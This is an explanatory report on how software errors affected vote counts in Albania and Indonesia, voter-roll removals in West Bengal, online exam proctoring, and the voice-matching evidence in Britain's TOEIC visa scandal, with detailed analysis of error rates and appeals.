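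The day after the vote, Ilirjan Celibashi, who heads the commission, called the test a complete success. Alfapress' *Celibashi announces the results in the five municipalities* quotes him as saying that the software's results matched the physical count almost 100 per cent. He said it had read the fronts of the ballots with complete accuracy but made some errors on the backs.

Matching totals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two kinds of error in Tepelenë can offset each other. Suppose a program processes 1,000 ballots, counts 20 twice and misses another 20. Its total is right, although it has mishandled 40 ballots. Only a ballot-by-ballot comparison would reveal these errors. The extra staff who watched the counters also contributed to the close match, so it does not show how the software would perform without them.

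Getting the winner right in Tepelenë was much easier than it would be in a close race. The Socialist candidate beat his only opponent by 3,261 votes to 928, so the software could have misread hundreds of ballots without changing the outcome.

Celibashi considers counting the most useful job for AI in elections. He told Euronews Albania in *Artificial Intelligence in the 2027 Elections* that he expects it to save time and improve accuracy but not to replace counters, since someone must still show each ballot to the camera. In late October 2026, he said that AI could count ballots in the capital, Tirana, in the 2027 local elections, according to 24 Orë's *Zgjedhjet 2027, Celibashi*. A week later, Abc News' *Numërim me Inteligjencë Artificiale në dy KZAZ* reported a more limited plan for a technical test in two electoral zones, which would not affect the 2027 result. Celibashi had already said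 after the Tepelenë trial that official use would require changing the electoral code.

### Publish first or check first?

Both countries kept a manual count as the legal result, but they differed in when people checked the software's work.

| | Indonesia, 2024 | Albania, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the software read** | Handwritten totals on tally sheets | Marks on individual ballots |
| **Scale** | Nationwide, more than 820,000 stations | A trial in one municipality |
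| **Main check on the software** | Officials and the public, largely after publication | Staff in the room, during the count |
| **How to trace an error** | Compare a station's totals with the photograph of its sheet | Recount the ballots |

In Albania, party representatives urged the commission to delay releasing the software's results to avoid creating distrust in the technology. When the double counting began, staff could deal with it in the counting room. In Indonesia, similar early problems appeared on a national website under the commission's name during a presidential election.

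Indonesia's design made errors easier to trace than Albania's, because anyone could compare a few numbers with one photograph and see whether the software had misread them. When an Albanian total is wrong by one vote, the total doesn't show which ballot caused the error. The paper ballots still allow a recount, or a risk-limiting audit, which checks a random sample of ballots to limit the chance of confirming a wrong winner.

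Sirekap's defenders argue that publishing the photographs let the public find the mistakes. Marsudi called the system a means of transparency and said errors fell as the commission acted on complaints. Some critics wanted more openness. Hadar Nafis Gumay, who heads the election group Netgrit, said people should be able to see all the data, including the wrong figures. In Rumah Pemilu's *Sirekap’s Evaluation and Recommendations for the 2024 Regional Elections*, he criticised the commission for closing the display early. Ainun Najib, a co-founder of Kawal Pemilu, thought Sirekap could be "perfect" with a bit of fixing.

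This is a strong argument for publishing photographs, but a weaker one for publishing unchecked totals. The commission could have put the photographs online on election night and added each station's totals once a person had compared them with the sheet. Marsudi and Hadar, who disagreed about much else, both recommended checking before publication. Public scrutiny is also uneven. Hilbert said that the commission corrected many mistakes only after they went viral, and a wrong total for a presidential frontrunner is far more likely to go viral than one for an obscure legislative candidate.

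Checking first takes time, which is a problem in a country where slow results feed rumours of rigging. Reza Lesmana, a technology expert at Jaga Suara, another volunteer monitoring project, said stricter verification was one reason uploads slowed after the first three days. His group recommended letting polling staff correct the figures themselves. That would spread the work across 820,000 polling places, leaving each team only a few sheets to check. A dishonest official could then enter a false total, but anyone could spot the change by comparing the total with the photograph beside it.

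## What happened when software flagged millions of voters in West Bengal?

In West Bengal, people flagged by software could lose their vote, whereas Indonesia's misread totals had no legal force. The software compared voters' details with an old electoral roll, and in December 2025 it flagged about 13.1 million people, roughly one voter in six. Officials and then judicial officers reviewed the cases, and 2.7 million people had lost their place on the roll by early April 2026. Very few of those who appealed got a decision before the state voted later that month.

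In 2025 the Election Commission of India began a Special Intensive Revision (SIR), which required voters to register again. It started in Bihar and went on to 12 states and territories, including West Bengal. Voters there did not have to show documents if they could link themselves or a relative to an entry on the state's 2002 roll. The draft roll of 16 December listed about 3.2 million people without such a link. The Commission called them "unmapped" and summoned them to hearings, where they had to produce one of 13 documents.

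Software also checked the links that other voters had supplied. If a link looked implausible, the Commission called it a "logical discrepancy", and this category soon became much larger than the unmapped one.

### Machine reading and five fixed rules

The 2002 roll was on paper and mostly in Bengali. The Commission had it digitised, and software then converted the names into English letters, according to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative news organisation. Local officials typed in the details from voters' new forms. Another program compared the new entries with the old ones and applied a set of rules.

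It would be misleading to call this whole system AI. Reading characters from a scanned page normally takes a trained model, as in Indonesia's vote-counting app. The Commission has not published its algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether a trained model or a fixed table of letters handled the conversion into English. The tests for logical discrepancies were fixed rules. As The Reporters' Collective lists them, the software flagged a voter if:

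- more than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor;
- the age gap between the voter and a parent was under 15 or over 45 years;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter;
- the relative's name did not match the entry on the old roll; or
- the voter's gender did not fit their name.

SCC Online's *West Bengal SIR*, a summary of a Supreme Court order from January 2026, puts the upper limit for parents at 50 years and does not mention the gender rule. The Commission reportedly kept changing the software during the revision, which may explain the difference.

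Rules like these flag ordinary families. A man who had a child at 46 breaks the 45-year limit, and seven grandchildren who all name the same grandfather break the limit of six. Small reading errors can also get a voter flagged. Suppose a father was 31 in 2002 and his child was 12. If the software misread his age as 81, the age gap would grow from 19 years to 69, and the child would be flagged.

The software flagged some names as mismatches even when it had read every letter correctly. Many members of the Oraon, an indigenous community, spell their surname "Xalxo" in English, but the software converted the Bengali spelling into "Khalkho" and reported a mismatch. It also flagged people whose names appeared as "Mohammed" on one roll and "Md" on the other, or as "Chattopadhyay" and "Chatterjee". A list of common variants could have prevented many of these flags. Local officials told the Collective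 that minor inconsistencies far outnumbered serious ones.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurately the software read the 2002 roll. A senior state-level official told the Collective, "We don't know if the digitisation was 95% accurate or 60% accurate." Roughly 67 million people on the draft roll had a link to the 2002 roll. Even at 95% accuracy, the software would have wrongly flagged more than 3 million of them if each misread entry broke a match.

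The Commission already had reason to be careful, because in Bihar it had given up using software to look for duplicate voters and told the Supreme Court that the software's accuracy was "variable" and that many suspected duplicates were not duplicates. In a letter of 29 December, West Bengal's chief electoral office acknowledged "sporadic errors" in the converted roll, and it let officials excuse unmapped voters from a hearing if their names appeared on the paper copy.

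### From 13.1 million flags to 2.7 million removals

| Date | Stage | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | Flagged for a logical discrepancy | 13.1 |
| 2 January 2026 | Still flagged, according to a press report | 9.5 |
| 19 January | In the category, according to the Supreme Court | about 13.6 |
| Late February | Cases sent to judicial officers, including unmapped voters | about 6 |
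| Early April | Found ineligible and removed | 2.7 |

The Commission did not explain how it resolved 3.6 million cases by early January, or why the number then rose again. It was still adding filters to the software, which may explain the rise, but the counts may also have covered slightly different groups.

Officials were supposed to review every flag. The Commission told the Supreme Court that electoral registration officers, who manage each constituency's voter roll, signed the notices "after application of mind" and that the software did not generate them automatically. Two of these officers told the Collective that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 notices a day. If four people split 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, each would have less than 30 seconds per notice. The officers printed the notices in bulk from the Commission's application.

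Many of the people doing this work knew that the flags were poor. One booth-level officer, who deals with the voters of a single polling station, said he would not have summoned half the people called in his area if the choice had been his. Another sent a notice to everyone on the list, even if the discrepancy was a single syllable, saying, "I will not risk it." Sending a notice was safe, but an officer who dropped a flag might have to answer for it later, so flags stood even where officials had little faith in them.

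On 19 January the Supreme Court ordered the Commission to display the names of flagged voters in public places and give them ten more days to submit documents. It also let voters send a representative and required officials to certify that they had received the documents. By 24 January, officials had prepared more than 15 million notices and delivered 9.5 million, but only 3 million people had attended a hearing, and the final roll was due in three weeks.

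A month later the Court took the decisions away from the registration officers. The Commission and the state government were arguing over whether the state had supplied officials senior enough to decide the cases, and the Court saw a "trust deficit" between them. With both sides' agreement, it asked the Calcutta High Court to assign serving and former judges to the pending cases (Supreme Court of India, *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors*, order of 20 February 2026). The Supreme Court expected the work to take a week to ten days.

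Around 700 judicial officers from three states handled roughly 6 million cases, according to The Pioneer's *SC directs ECI to increase strength of West Bengal SIR tribunals*. The work took about six weeks. Each officer handled about 8,600 cases on average, or some 200 a day with no days off. In an eight-hour day, each case would get a little over two minutes.

The judicial officers found 2,716,393 people ineligible. Many reports give a larger total for the whole revision. International IDEA's *Electoral roll revision restricts voter participation in West Bengal polls* gives a figure of up to 9.1 million names, nearly 12 per cent of the electorate. Most of those were voters whom officials had listed as dead, absent or duplicated, and their cases never went to a judicial officer.

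The Wire, an Indian news site, classified the surnames on the published lists of people removed by judicial officers and found that 70.2 per cent were Muslim, compared with 23.6 per cent of the state's electorate. On those figures, a Muslim voter was more than seven times as likely as another voter to be removed. Showing that decisions about Muslims were also less accurate would require knowing how many removals in each group were mistaken. One likely cause of the disparity is the name rule, because the software treated common short forms of names such as "Mohammed" and "Sheikh" as mismatches. The Muslim-majority districts of Malda and Murshidabad had few unmapped voters at first and became hotspots only when the search for logical discrepancies began.

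### Does a 47 per cent rejection rate vindicate the flags?

The Commission's best evidence for its software came from the judicial officers, who did not work for the Commission. On 13 April its counsel told the Supreme Court that the officers had rejected 47 per cent of the cases before them, as Roy reported in *Can't Interfere with Poll Results* (2026). The final totals put the figure at about 45 per cent. If the officers were right, the software had flagged a very large number of people who should not have been on the roll.

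The rate is lower when the cases that officials had already dropped are included. Even if all 2.7 million people removed were ineligible and came from the December list of 13.1 million, only about 21 per cent of the original flags would have been correct. The true share is lower still if some of those removed were unmapped voters or were eligible.

A rejection also meant only that a judicial officer was not satisfied with a voter's proof. A genuine voter could fail because a certificate was missing or a name had changed. Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court suggested that the Commission had changed what it asked people to prove, telling its counsel, "Now you are improvising." The Commission had said in the Bihar case that people on the old roll need not produce documents, but in West Bengal its counsel said that they had to show they were the same people as those listed on that roll.

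Bagchi also expected the judicial officers to make mistakes. He said that 70 per cent accuracy should count as excellent for someone going through 1,000 documents a day. He was illustrating the effect of the deadline, not reporting a measured rate, but 70 per cent accuracy over 6 million cases would mean 1.8 million wrong decisions, some removing eligible voters and others keeping ineligible ones. Bagchi concluded that there had to be a "robust appellate forum".

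### Eight days to win an appeal

The Supreme Court ordered appeal tribunals on 10 March, and the Commission formally set up 19 of them ten days later, each headed by a former chief justice or senior judge. The tribunals still had no common procedure on 6 April, when the Court asked for a committee to write one by the next day. The Court also told officials to issue receipts for appeals filed on paper, and said that voters who complained they had not been given reasons could raise this with the tribunals.

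The tribunals opened on 13 April. The state was to vote on 23 and 29 April, and an appeal had to succeed by 21 or 27 April, respectively, for the voter to take part. That left eight days for appeals in the constituencies that voted first and 14 in the others. More than 3.4 million appeals were already waiting, so each tribunal would have needed to decide about 12,000 a day to finish in time. The Wire reported that they decided only a tiny number before polling day.

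Voters asked the Supreme Court of India to restore them to the roll while their appeals were pending. The Court refused on 13 April, saying that a neutral body of judicial officers had now checked their cases. It added that if a pending appeal could restore a vote, people who had appealed against someone else's registration might also demand that the other person lose their vote.

This treats both sides' appeals alike, but the voters who had been removed bear the consequences of mistakes. An eligible person who misses an election cannot vote in it later, and officials cannot withdraw an ineligible person's vote because the ballot is secret. It therefore mattered a great deal which error was likely to be more common, but nobody had checked a sample of the removals to find out.

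Voters removed over a discrepancy such as an odd spelling on a 24-year-old roll could also lose welfare benefits if they missed the 15-day deadline to appeal. By September, neither the Commission nor the Court had said whether late appeals would be accepted. The state government decided to keep paying benefits to people who had appealed, but a senior official told The Telegraph, an Indian newspaper, that those who had not appealed would receive nothing.

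### What does the 91 per cent success rate show?

By 7 August the tribunals had decided 82,782 appeals out of about 3.8 million. Of these, 75,443 ended with the voter on the roll and 7,339 with the voter off it, according to Bar and Bench's *West Bengal SIR*, which used figures from a freedom of information request. That 91 per cent inclusion rate seems to suggest that the judicial officers had been wrong about nearly everyone.

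Some of the 75,443 people counted as "inclusions" may never have lost their place on the roll, because the tribunals heard two kinds of appeal. Some came from people who wanted to get back on the roll, while others asked the tribunals to remove someone whom the judicial officers had accepted. As The Wire points out, an "inclusion" could mean that a person's appeal to return had succeeded or that an appeal to remove them had failed.

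The number of appeals of each kind is disputed. On 25 August, lawyers told the Supreme Court that 80 per cent of the appeals sought to remove other people, Jain reported in *West Bengal SIR* (2026). The Commission's first affidavit in September gave no breakdown, according to The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). A later reply, covered by Roy in *SIR did not affect electoral results*, gave very different numbers.

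| | Petitioners' lawyers, August | Election Commission, late September |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals by removed voters | about 0.7 million | 2.22 million |
| Appeals against other people's inclusion | about 3.1 million | 1.61 million |
| **Total** | **about 3.8 million** | **3.83 million** |

The Commission's breakdown is probably more reliable, because the Commission ran the filing system and the Court had ordered it to produce the data. On its figures, 58 per cent of appeals came from removed voters, so the August claim that most appeals sought to remove other people was wrong. But 1.61 million appeals sought to remove people whom judicial officers had just approved, which is still a remarkable number. In October the Commission cited earlier Supreme Court orders to justify filing these appeals (Shrivastava, 2026, *ECI Cites Supreme Court Orders To Justify Filing Of 16.10 Lakh Appeals*).

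Even if all the inclusions were successful appeals by removed voters, the people who appealed may have differed from those who did not. Someone with good documents, or help from a party worker, had more reason to appeal. In some places, few of the removed voters can have appealed. The judicial officers removed 55,420 people in the Lalgola constituency, where the tribunals received only 7,615 appeals of both kinds. By August, six people there were back on the roll.

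The tribunals did not hear the cases in random order either. Bagchi said election candidates had gone first because they could not be denied the chance to stand. The Court also told petitioners they could ask a tribunal for an early hearing, which favours people with lawyers. Murshidabad district accounted for about 20 per cent of all appeals, but its 595 decided cases made up less than half a per cent of the decisions by late September. Bagchi had also told the tribunals to work on "the principles of inclusion", so they may have accepted weaker proof than the judicial officers did.

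For these reasons, the 91 per cent cannot simply be applied to all 2.7 million people who were removed. If it did hold for all of them, the judicial officers wrongly removed about 2.5 million people, but the number could be closer to 75,000 if the tribunals happened to hear almost all the strong cases first. The Commission or the Court could have narrowed that range with little work by having the tribunals hear 1,000 removals chosen at random, whether or not the voter had appealed. A sample of that size would have given the share of mistaken removals to within about three percentage points.

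The decided cases are still evidence against the judicial officers' review. Tens of thousands of people were probably eligible but could not vote, and the success rate has stayed high as the tribunals have decided more cases. Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners, put it at about 93 per cent in November, according to Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR*.

### Could the removals have changed the result?

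At the hearing on 13 April, Bagchi said the Court could not interfere with an election result unless the number of excluded voters was enormous. If 10 per cent of voters could not vote and the winner led by more than 10 per cent, he saw no case for intervening. If the margin was below 5 per cent, he said, the judges would "have to apply our mind".

Comparing the number of removals with the winning margin overstates how often a result could change, though it is a sensible first step. Suppose officials removed 10,000 people from the roll in a constituency, 5,000 of them wrongly, and 4,500 of those 5,000 would have voted. If 80 per cent of the 4,500 favoured the runner-up and the rest favoured the winner, the runner-up lost a net 2,700 votes. A winner with a margin of 3,000 would still have won without the wrongful removals, even though total removals were more than three times the margin. If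 the margin had been below 2,700, the wrongful removals would have decided the seat.

Derek O'Brien, a member of parliament for the Trinamool Congress party, asked the Court to void the results in 31 constituencies and order fresh polls once the tribunals had decided the appeals. The Commission replied that he had mixed up different kinds of removal. In four of the seats it named, the judicial officers had removed fewer people than the party's losing margin. It also pointed to 21 seats where removals exceeded the margin but the party had won.

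The four seats are a good answer as far as they go, because the removals could not have changed those results. The 21 seats weaken O'Brien's suggestion that the removals worked only against his party, but they also add to the number of places where an accurate roll might have produced a different winner.

The Commission also argued that the law allows challenges to a result only through an election petition, and that the Court had already upheld the West Bengal revision on 27 May. That judgment arose from petitions about Bihar, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law. Bihar had no list of logical discrepancies, according to Bagchi. A ruling that the Commission may revise the roll in this way does not establish how accurate its flags were in West Bengal.

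### Appeals after the election

In August the Court declined to set a deadline for the tribunals, Jain reported. Two weeks later the Court said the tribunals should finish at least before the 2029 parliamentary elections, according to Roy. By late September they had decided 126,194 appeals, an average of about 750 a day since they opened. At that pace, the removed voters' appeals alone would take nearly eight years.

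On 23 November the Court told the tribunals to hear removed voters first and postponed appeals against other people's inclusion, which it did not consider urgent. It also ordered the Commission to add more tribunals, as Roy reported in *West Bengal SIR*, and gave priority to voters in Kolkata, where a city election was due in December. Bhushan had asked the judges to consider letting people with pending appeals vote in the local elections. He said more than 200,000 people in the city were off the roll and waiting for a decision. At the earlier pace, their cases would take about nine months.

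## Do exam monitors catch cheats, and whom do they wrongly accuse?

Nobody checked a random sample of the removals in West Bengal, so the share of mistaken flags is unknown. Exam software is easier to test, because researchers can ask some volunteers to cheat and the rest to be honest. When staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands did this during the pandemic, the software missed every cheat. In October 2020, another company's software flagged more than a third of the people who sat California's bar exam for new lawyers online. In Britain, after a fraud in an English test, the government cancelled thousands of visas based on voice-recognition software. The fraud was real, but courts are still hearing cases about people whom the software linked to it.

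### How remote monitoring scores a candidate

Remote exam monitoring, or online proctoring, records candidates through their webcam and microphone and tracks what they do on the computer. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) describes how Proctorio, a widely used product, turns these records into a score.

Proctorio looks for events such as a second face on camera, a candidate leaving the room, head and eye movements, noise, copying and pasting, or a switch to another window. The teacher gives each kind of event a weight, and the software combines the weighted measurements into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, a level up to 35 counts as low, 36 to 59 as medium and 60 or more as high. Finding faces and eyes in a video normally takes a trained model, but people choose the weights and limits.

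The software also counts "abnormalities", which are differences between a candidate and the group average in, for example, mouse movement, scrolling or the time taken to finish. If most of the class cheats in the same way, their behaviour sets the average, and an honest candidate with unusual habits may stand out instead.

Teachers can change the settings before, during or after an exam, so a candidate's suspicion level can rise from medium to high after the exam even though the recording is the same.

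### Thirty students and six cheats

The Twente researchers recruited 30 volunteers from the university's 720 bachelor's students in computer science and paid them to sit a test that did not count towards their degree. They told six of them to cheat in any way they could think of and five to act nervously, by moving, looking around or muttering more than usual. The other 19 took the test as they would a real exam. Six staff members then divided up the recordings, so that each had one reviewer, and reviewed them without knowing which students were the cheats.

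| | Six cheats | 24 honest students |
|---|---|---|
| **Proctorio flagged** | 0 | 0 |
| **A human reviewer suspected** | 1 | 1 |

Most of the cheats used technical tricks. Several used a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, to look things up during the test. One lowered his microphone volume and talked to friends on a call. Another used paper notes and sent a photo of the test to a friend. Proctorio detected odd screen sizes on the virtual machines, but it also detected them for many honest students.

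The student the reviewers caught had shared her screen with a friend, who searched for the answers and read them out. Proctorio had locked her out several times when she tried to switch screens, which may have drawn attention to her. The reviewers also relied on the software's suspicion level to decide how much of each recording to watch. They watched all of it if the level was above 30, looked at the suspicious moments if it was between 21 and 30, and made a spot check if it was 20 or lower. One of the cheats scored 13, so the rule required only a spot check of that recording.

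With the default settings, no recording scored above 51, so none reached the high band, and the top score belonged to an honest student. The researchers then tried stricter settings, designed with the cheats in mind. When they gave more weight to sound, nine of the 40 recordings scored 60 or more (there were more recordings than students because some students had to restart). The nine came from both cheats and honest students. The main result therefore depended on a lenient threshold to avoid false flags.

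Finally, the researchers looked for settings that would put each cheat, taken individually, in the top 20 per cent of suspicion levels, which Eindhoven University of Technology recommends that staff always review. For three of the six, no combination of settings worked. A better threshold would not have caught these three, because the recordings did not contain enough evidence of what they had done.

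### How much can 30 students prove?

Six cheats are too few for a precise estimate of how many the monitor catches. A monitor that caught 39 per cent of cheats would miss all six about one time in 20, so Twente's result is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from zero to about 39 per cent. The evidence on false flags is similarly imprecise. A monitor that flagged 12 per cent of honest students would flag none of 24 about one time in 20. In an exam with 10,000 honest candidates, that rate would mean 1,200 people wrongly flagged.

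The cheats were also unusually capable. They were computer scientists who could share ideas, and the researchers had asked them to concentrate on technical methods. Ordinary students might be easier to catch, but an earlier informal test at Twente found that Proctorio hardly ever detected old-fashioned cheat sheets, which a student can keep below chest height, out of a laptop camera's view.

The students had nothing at stake, which could have affected both results. Cheats and honest students alike may have looked calmer than they would in a real exam, although five of the honest students were acting. The experiment also tested only one product, as it existed at the time.

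Monitoring may still deter cheating. Most of the Twente students thought it would, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it. They cite a study by Dendir and Maxwell in which average scores in two online courses fell by 10 to 20 per cent after webcam monitoring began. Less cheating would explain the fall, but anxiety might explain some of it too. In another experiment, monitored students did slightly worse than unmonitored ones, which Hylton and colleagues blamed on anxiety. Even if monitoring does deter cheating, that is not evidence that a particular flag is correct.

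### A third of California's online candidates

ExamSoft's monitoring software flagged 3,190 of the nearly 9,000 people who took California's bar exam online in October 2020, or about 35 per cent. The figure was reported by EFF, an American group that campaigns for digital rights, which took it from a meeting of the state's Committee of Bar Examiners.

If even half of the 3,190 flagged candidates had cheated, that would be about 1,600 people, or 18 per cent of everyone who sat the exam online. If 2 per cent cheated and the software caught them all, only about 6 per cent of its flags were correct, and it flagged 34 per cent of honest candidates. EFF inferred that the vast majority of those flagged had not cheated, and these figures support that, though the State Bar was still waiting for many candidates to reply when EFF wrote this.

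Equipment problems caused some of the flags. Many people with Lenovo laptops were flagged because the software could not use the built-in microphone, although the microphone had worked in the practice exam. The software may have been correct that it detected no sound, but it was a mistake to treat silence as a sign of misconduct. The software flagged other candidates for using a phone during the exam, when they had reportedly rung technical support.

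The software also commonly flagged candidates for leaving the camera's view. EFF argued that it might have failed to recognise a face that was there, and that this was more likely to happen to Black and Brown candidates. If so, an honest candidate's risk of being flagged would depend partly on skin colour, and an overall false-positive rate would not show the difference.

The State Bar sent candidates formal notices with descriptions such as "No audible sound was detected" and asked for a reply within ten days. Candidates could not watch the video before replying. Meanwhile, the State Bar withheld their scores, and they could not apply for the next exam. Its guidelines required it to prove a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. The Committee of Bar Examiners had said that "everything is going well", but the deans of several law schools asked the State Bar to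 let candidates see the video before replying.

In Twente, a fifth of the students cheated and the software flagged nobody. A different product flagged a third of examinees in California, where the true share of cheats was probably far lower. A flag rate is therefore not a reliable measure of cheating, since it may reflect the software's settings or a faulty microphone.

Both cases date from early in the pandemic, and cheats have better tools now. In May 2026, two people in South Korea wore AI glasses to the Test of English for International Communication, according to IANS's *2 people caught cheating on English-language proficiency test using AI glasses* (2026). Such glasses can photograph a question and show the wearer an answer on the lens. Human supervisors became suspicious, and the organisers cancelled both results and banned the candidates for four years, but nobody knows how many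 other wearers went unnoticed. Software that watches for wandering eyes might not detect this kind of cheating, because the wearer can read the answer while facing the screen.

### Britain's English-test fraud

TOEIC had already caused a much larger scandal in Britain. From 2011, people applying for a student visa could use it to prove their English. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, ran it through independent test centres. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama showed organised cheating at two of them. Stand-ins, known as proxies, took the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to multiple-choice questions.

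Court cases, as well as software, provide evidence of the fraud. By 2019 courts had convicted 25 people who ran the fraud or helped to run it, according to *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022), a ruling on two immigration appeals, describes evidence from the criminal trials. One centre sold a "guaranteed pass" for £500, about three times the official fee, and paid its proxies £50 per exam. Its records for 795 tests listed a second name, probably a proxy's, beside the names of 145 candidates.

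The scores also looked odd, because 92 per cent of the speaking tests that ETS later declared invalid had marks at the level of a fluent speaker, compared with 28 per cent of the tests it cleared. The National Audit Office thought these marks, and the results at centres whose staff had been convicted, made it reasonable to conclude that people had cheated on a large scale. The Upper Tribunal gave less weight to a Home Office comparison between TOEIC marks and those in a rival test, because the marking schemes differed and the candidates may have differed too.

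### How ETS searched for repeated voices

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, asked ETS to find the proxies. ETS searched its recordings of the speaking test for voices that appeared under more than one name. Software first compared the voices, and two trained listeners in the United States then checked each match independently. ETS had never used voice recognition on TOEIC before, and it ran no pilot or control group. Programs that compare voices normally use a trained model, but the experts who later assessed the work did not know which program ETS had used.

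| Result | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| TOEIC tests in Britain and overseas, 2011–2014 | 66,471 |
| The software found a match | 58,464 (88% of tests) |
| Both listeners confirmed the match | 33,735 (58% of matches) |
| There was at least some doubt | 24,729 (42% of matches) |

ETS declared 33,663 of the tests taken in Britain invalid, meaning it saw clear evidence that a proxy had sat them. It called another 22,476 questionable and cleared only 2,222. The National Audit Office puts the invalid and questionable tests together at 97 per cent of the British total. A test could be questionable merely because ETS had found many invalid ones at the same centre.

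A search for repeated voices gives each recording many chances of a false match. Suppose a program compares one honest candidate's recording with 58,000 others and wrongly matches one pair in every 100,000. The chance of at least one false match is then about 44 per cent. ETS may have made fewer comparisons, and its program may have been more or less accurate. But an error rate that seems negligible for two recordings can make a false match likely across a whole archive, so the listeners' work was very important.

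Nineteen people with experience of similar checks did this work at first. ETS then added about 70 more, gave them training and an experienced "buddy", and dropped a few who did not meet its standard.

In June 2014 five British civil servants, none of them an expert in voice recognition, visited ETS to see the process and hear some recordings. The Home Office nevertheless told people with invalid results that their visas had expired and that they must leave the country immediately. It did this for two years before getting an independent expert's opinion. The APPG on TOEIC (2019), a cross-party group of MPs that took up the students' cause, reported that the Home Office had met experts confidentially in August 2014, and that the experts had asked for more information from ETS but never received it.

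By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left Britain, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, although some may have left for unrelated reasons. The Home Office did not cancel visas over questionable results, but it required those candidates to take a new test if they wanted an extension. But the MPs heard that the lists sent to universities did not show which students had which result, and that many universities withdrew every student named.

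### Two thousand innocent people, or fewer than 350?

Two experts from the same company estimated how many people ETS had wrongly classed as cheats. Philip Harrison did so for the National Union of Students in 2015, and Peter French did so for the Home Office in 2016.

| | Harrison, 2015 | French, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| **Software errors** | 1 to 20% | 2%, from a pilot on another ETS test |
| **Listeners' errors** | Up to 30% | Few, because they rejected 42% of matches |
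| **Innocent people with invalid results** | Up to 2,000 | Under 1%, or fewer than 350 |

Harrison's upper figure of about 2,000 comes from multiplying his two worst error rates, 20 per cent for the software and 30 per cent for the listeners, which gives 6 per cent of the 33,663 invalid tests. This treats the two listeners as one. If each independently made mistakes in 30 per cent of cases, both would be wrong only 9 per cent of the time, and the estimate would fall to about 600. If the listeners also tended to misjudge the recordings that the software got wrong, the estimate would be higher. Harrison had heard only a few recordings, and half of them were below the minimum quality for voice analysis.

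French had more information, including some details of the listeners' training, but his estimate still depended on the software doing as well on TOEIC as it had in the pilot. He took the listeners' many rejections as a sign of strict standards, but they could also be a sign of poor software. If only 2 per cent of the matches had been wrong, the listeners must have rejected many correct ones. That is possible, because they were supposed to reject a match if they had any doubt. But if a large share of the rejected matches were wrong, the software was much worse than the pilot suggested.

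French later told the MPs' inquiry that his figure held only "if the results that ETS had given the Home Office were correct". He also warned against using it to argue that a particular student had cheated.

In 2022 the Upper Tribunal reached a view close to French's. It accepted a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, or possibly 3, and found "no proper basis" for anything higher. Its ruling credits the lower figure to Harrison and the higher one to French, which is hard to reconcile with the MPs' account of who said what. Unlike the MPs, the judges had evidence tested by cross-examination. But 3 per cent of the invalid tests is still about 1,000, and nobody had measured the rate. ETS could have done so by running a few thousand recordings from properly supervised tests through the same software and listeners.

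The National Audit Office found anomalies that the Home Office had not investigated. About 100 invalid speaking tests had marks too low for a student visa, which is strange if a paid proxy had taken them. The Home Office replied that some visas required only a low score. ETS had also cleared just 93 people with the highest level of fluency, whereas a rival test had a clear cluster of candidates at that level. This suggests that the process may have been especially likely to accuse people who spoke excellent English, though it doesn't show how many were innocent.

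### Was it the candidate's recording?

Even a correct voice match could implicate the wrong person if ETS had attached the recording to the wrong candidate, and the audio files used for voice analysis no longer carried the original time, date and location. The National Audit Office describes a student whom the Home Office accused of cheating in a test in Leicester. He said he had taken the test in London that day, and his bank records placed him there. Officials told him this proved nothing, because a proxy could have sat the test for him.

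Some of the accused obtained their recordings and heard somebody else's voice. This could mean they had used a proxy or ETS had given them the wrong file. Peter Sommer, an expert in digital evidence, criticised the missing records in several cases and told the MPs that it was unsafe to rely on ETS's files alone. But under questioning in the Upper Tribunal, he accepted that he had found ways errors could happen but no evidence that they had, and he thought accidental mix-ups very unlikely.

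The tribunal found his concerns unpersuasive. Test centres that sold passes had good reason to credit each fake result to the customer who had paid for it, and ETS's worldwide business depended on matching results to candidates. These arguments make widespread mix-ups unlikely, but they are weaker against a rare error or a dishonest centre that replaced an honest candidate's answers. In a 2024 case, *Varkey*, the tribunal considered whether centres had done this using proxies who took the tests in hidden rooms at the same time as the candidates. It decided that a centre could have falsified a result without the candidate's knowledge, but that there was little evidence of such sophisticated methods.

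A recording can be correctly matched to a candidate and contain a proxy's voice without proving that the candidate was dishonest. In one of the criminal trials, a woman with good English said that a stranger sat down next to her at New London College and insisted on taking the test for her, despite her protests.

### What did the appeals establish?

By March 2019 tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals from people with an invalid or questionable test. Individuals won about 40 per cent of the appeals that were decided for one side or the other, and the Home Office won the rest. As in West Bengal, the people who appealed were not a random sample, so the 40 per cent is not an error rate. Many also won because of their family life in Britain, whatever the tribunal thought about the test.

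The Home Office's only analysis of why it lost cases covered its first 385 defeats. In 17 per cent of them, about 65 cases, the tribunal found the person innocent, and in 57 per cent it found that the Home Office had not proved cheating. Those 65 people amount to nearly a fifth of the 350 mistakes that French's estimate allowed for in the entire process, and many of the accused could appeal only from abroad at the time. Tribunals make mistakes too, but the comparison is a reason to doubt the lowest estimates.

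Many people had no right to appeal directly against the accusation and had to bring a human rights claim instead. In December 2017 the courts ruled that appeals from abroad did not adequately protect people's rights. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said the Home Office should have taken an "equally vigorous approach to protecting those who did not cheat".

### Who had to prove what?

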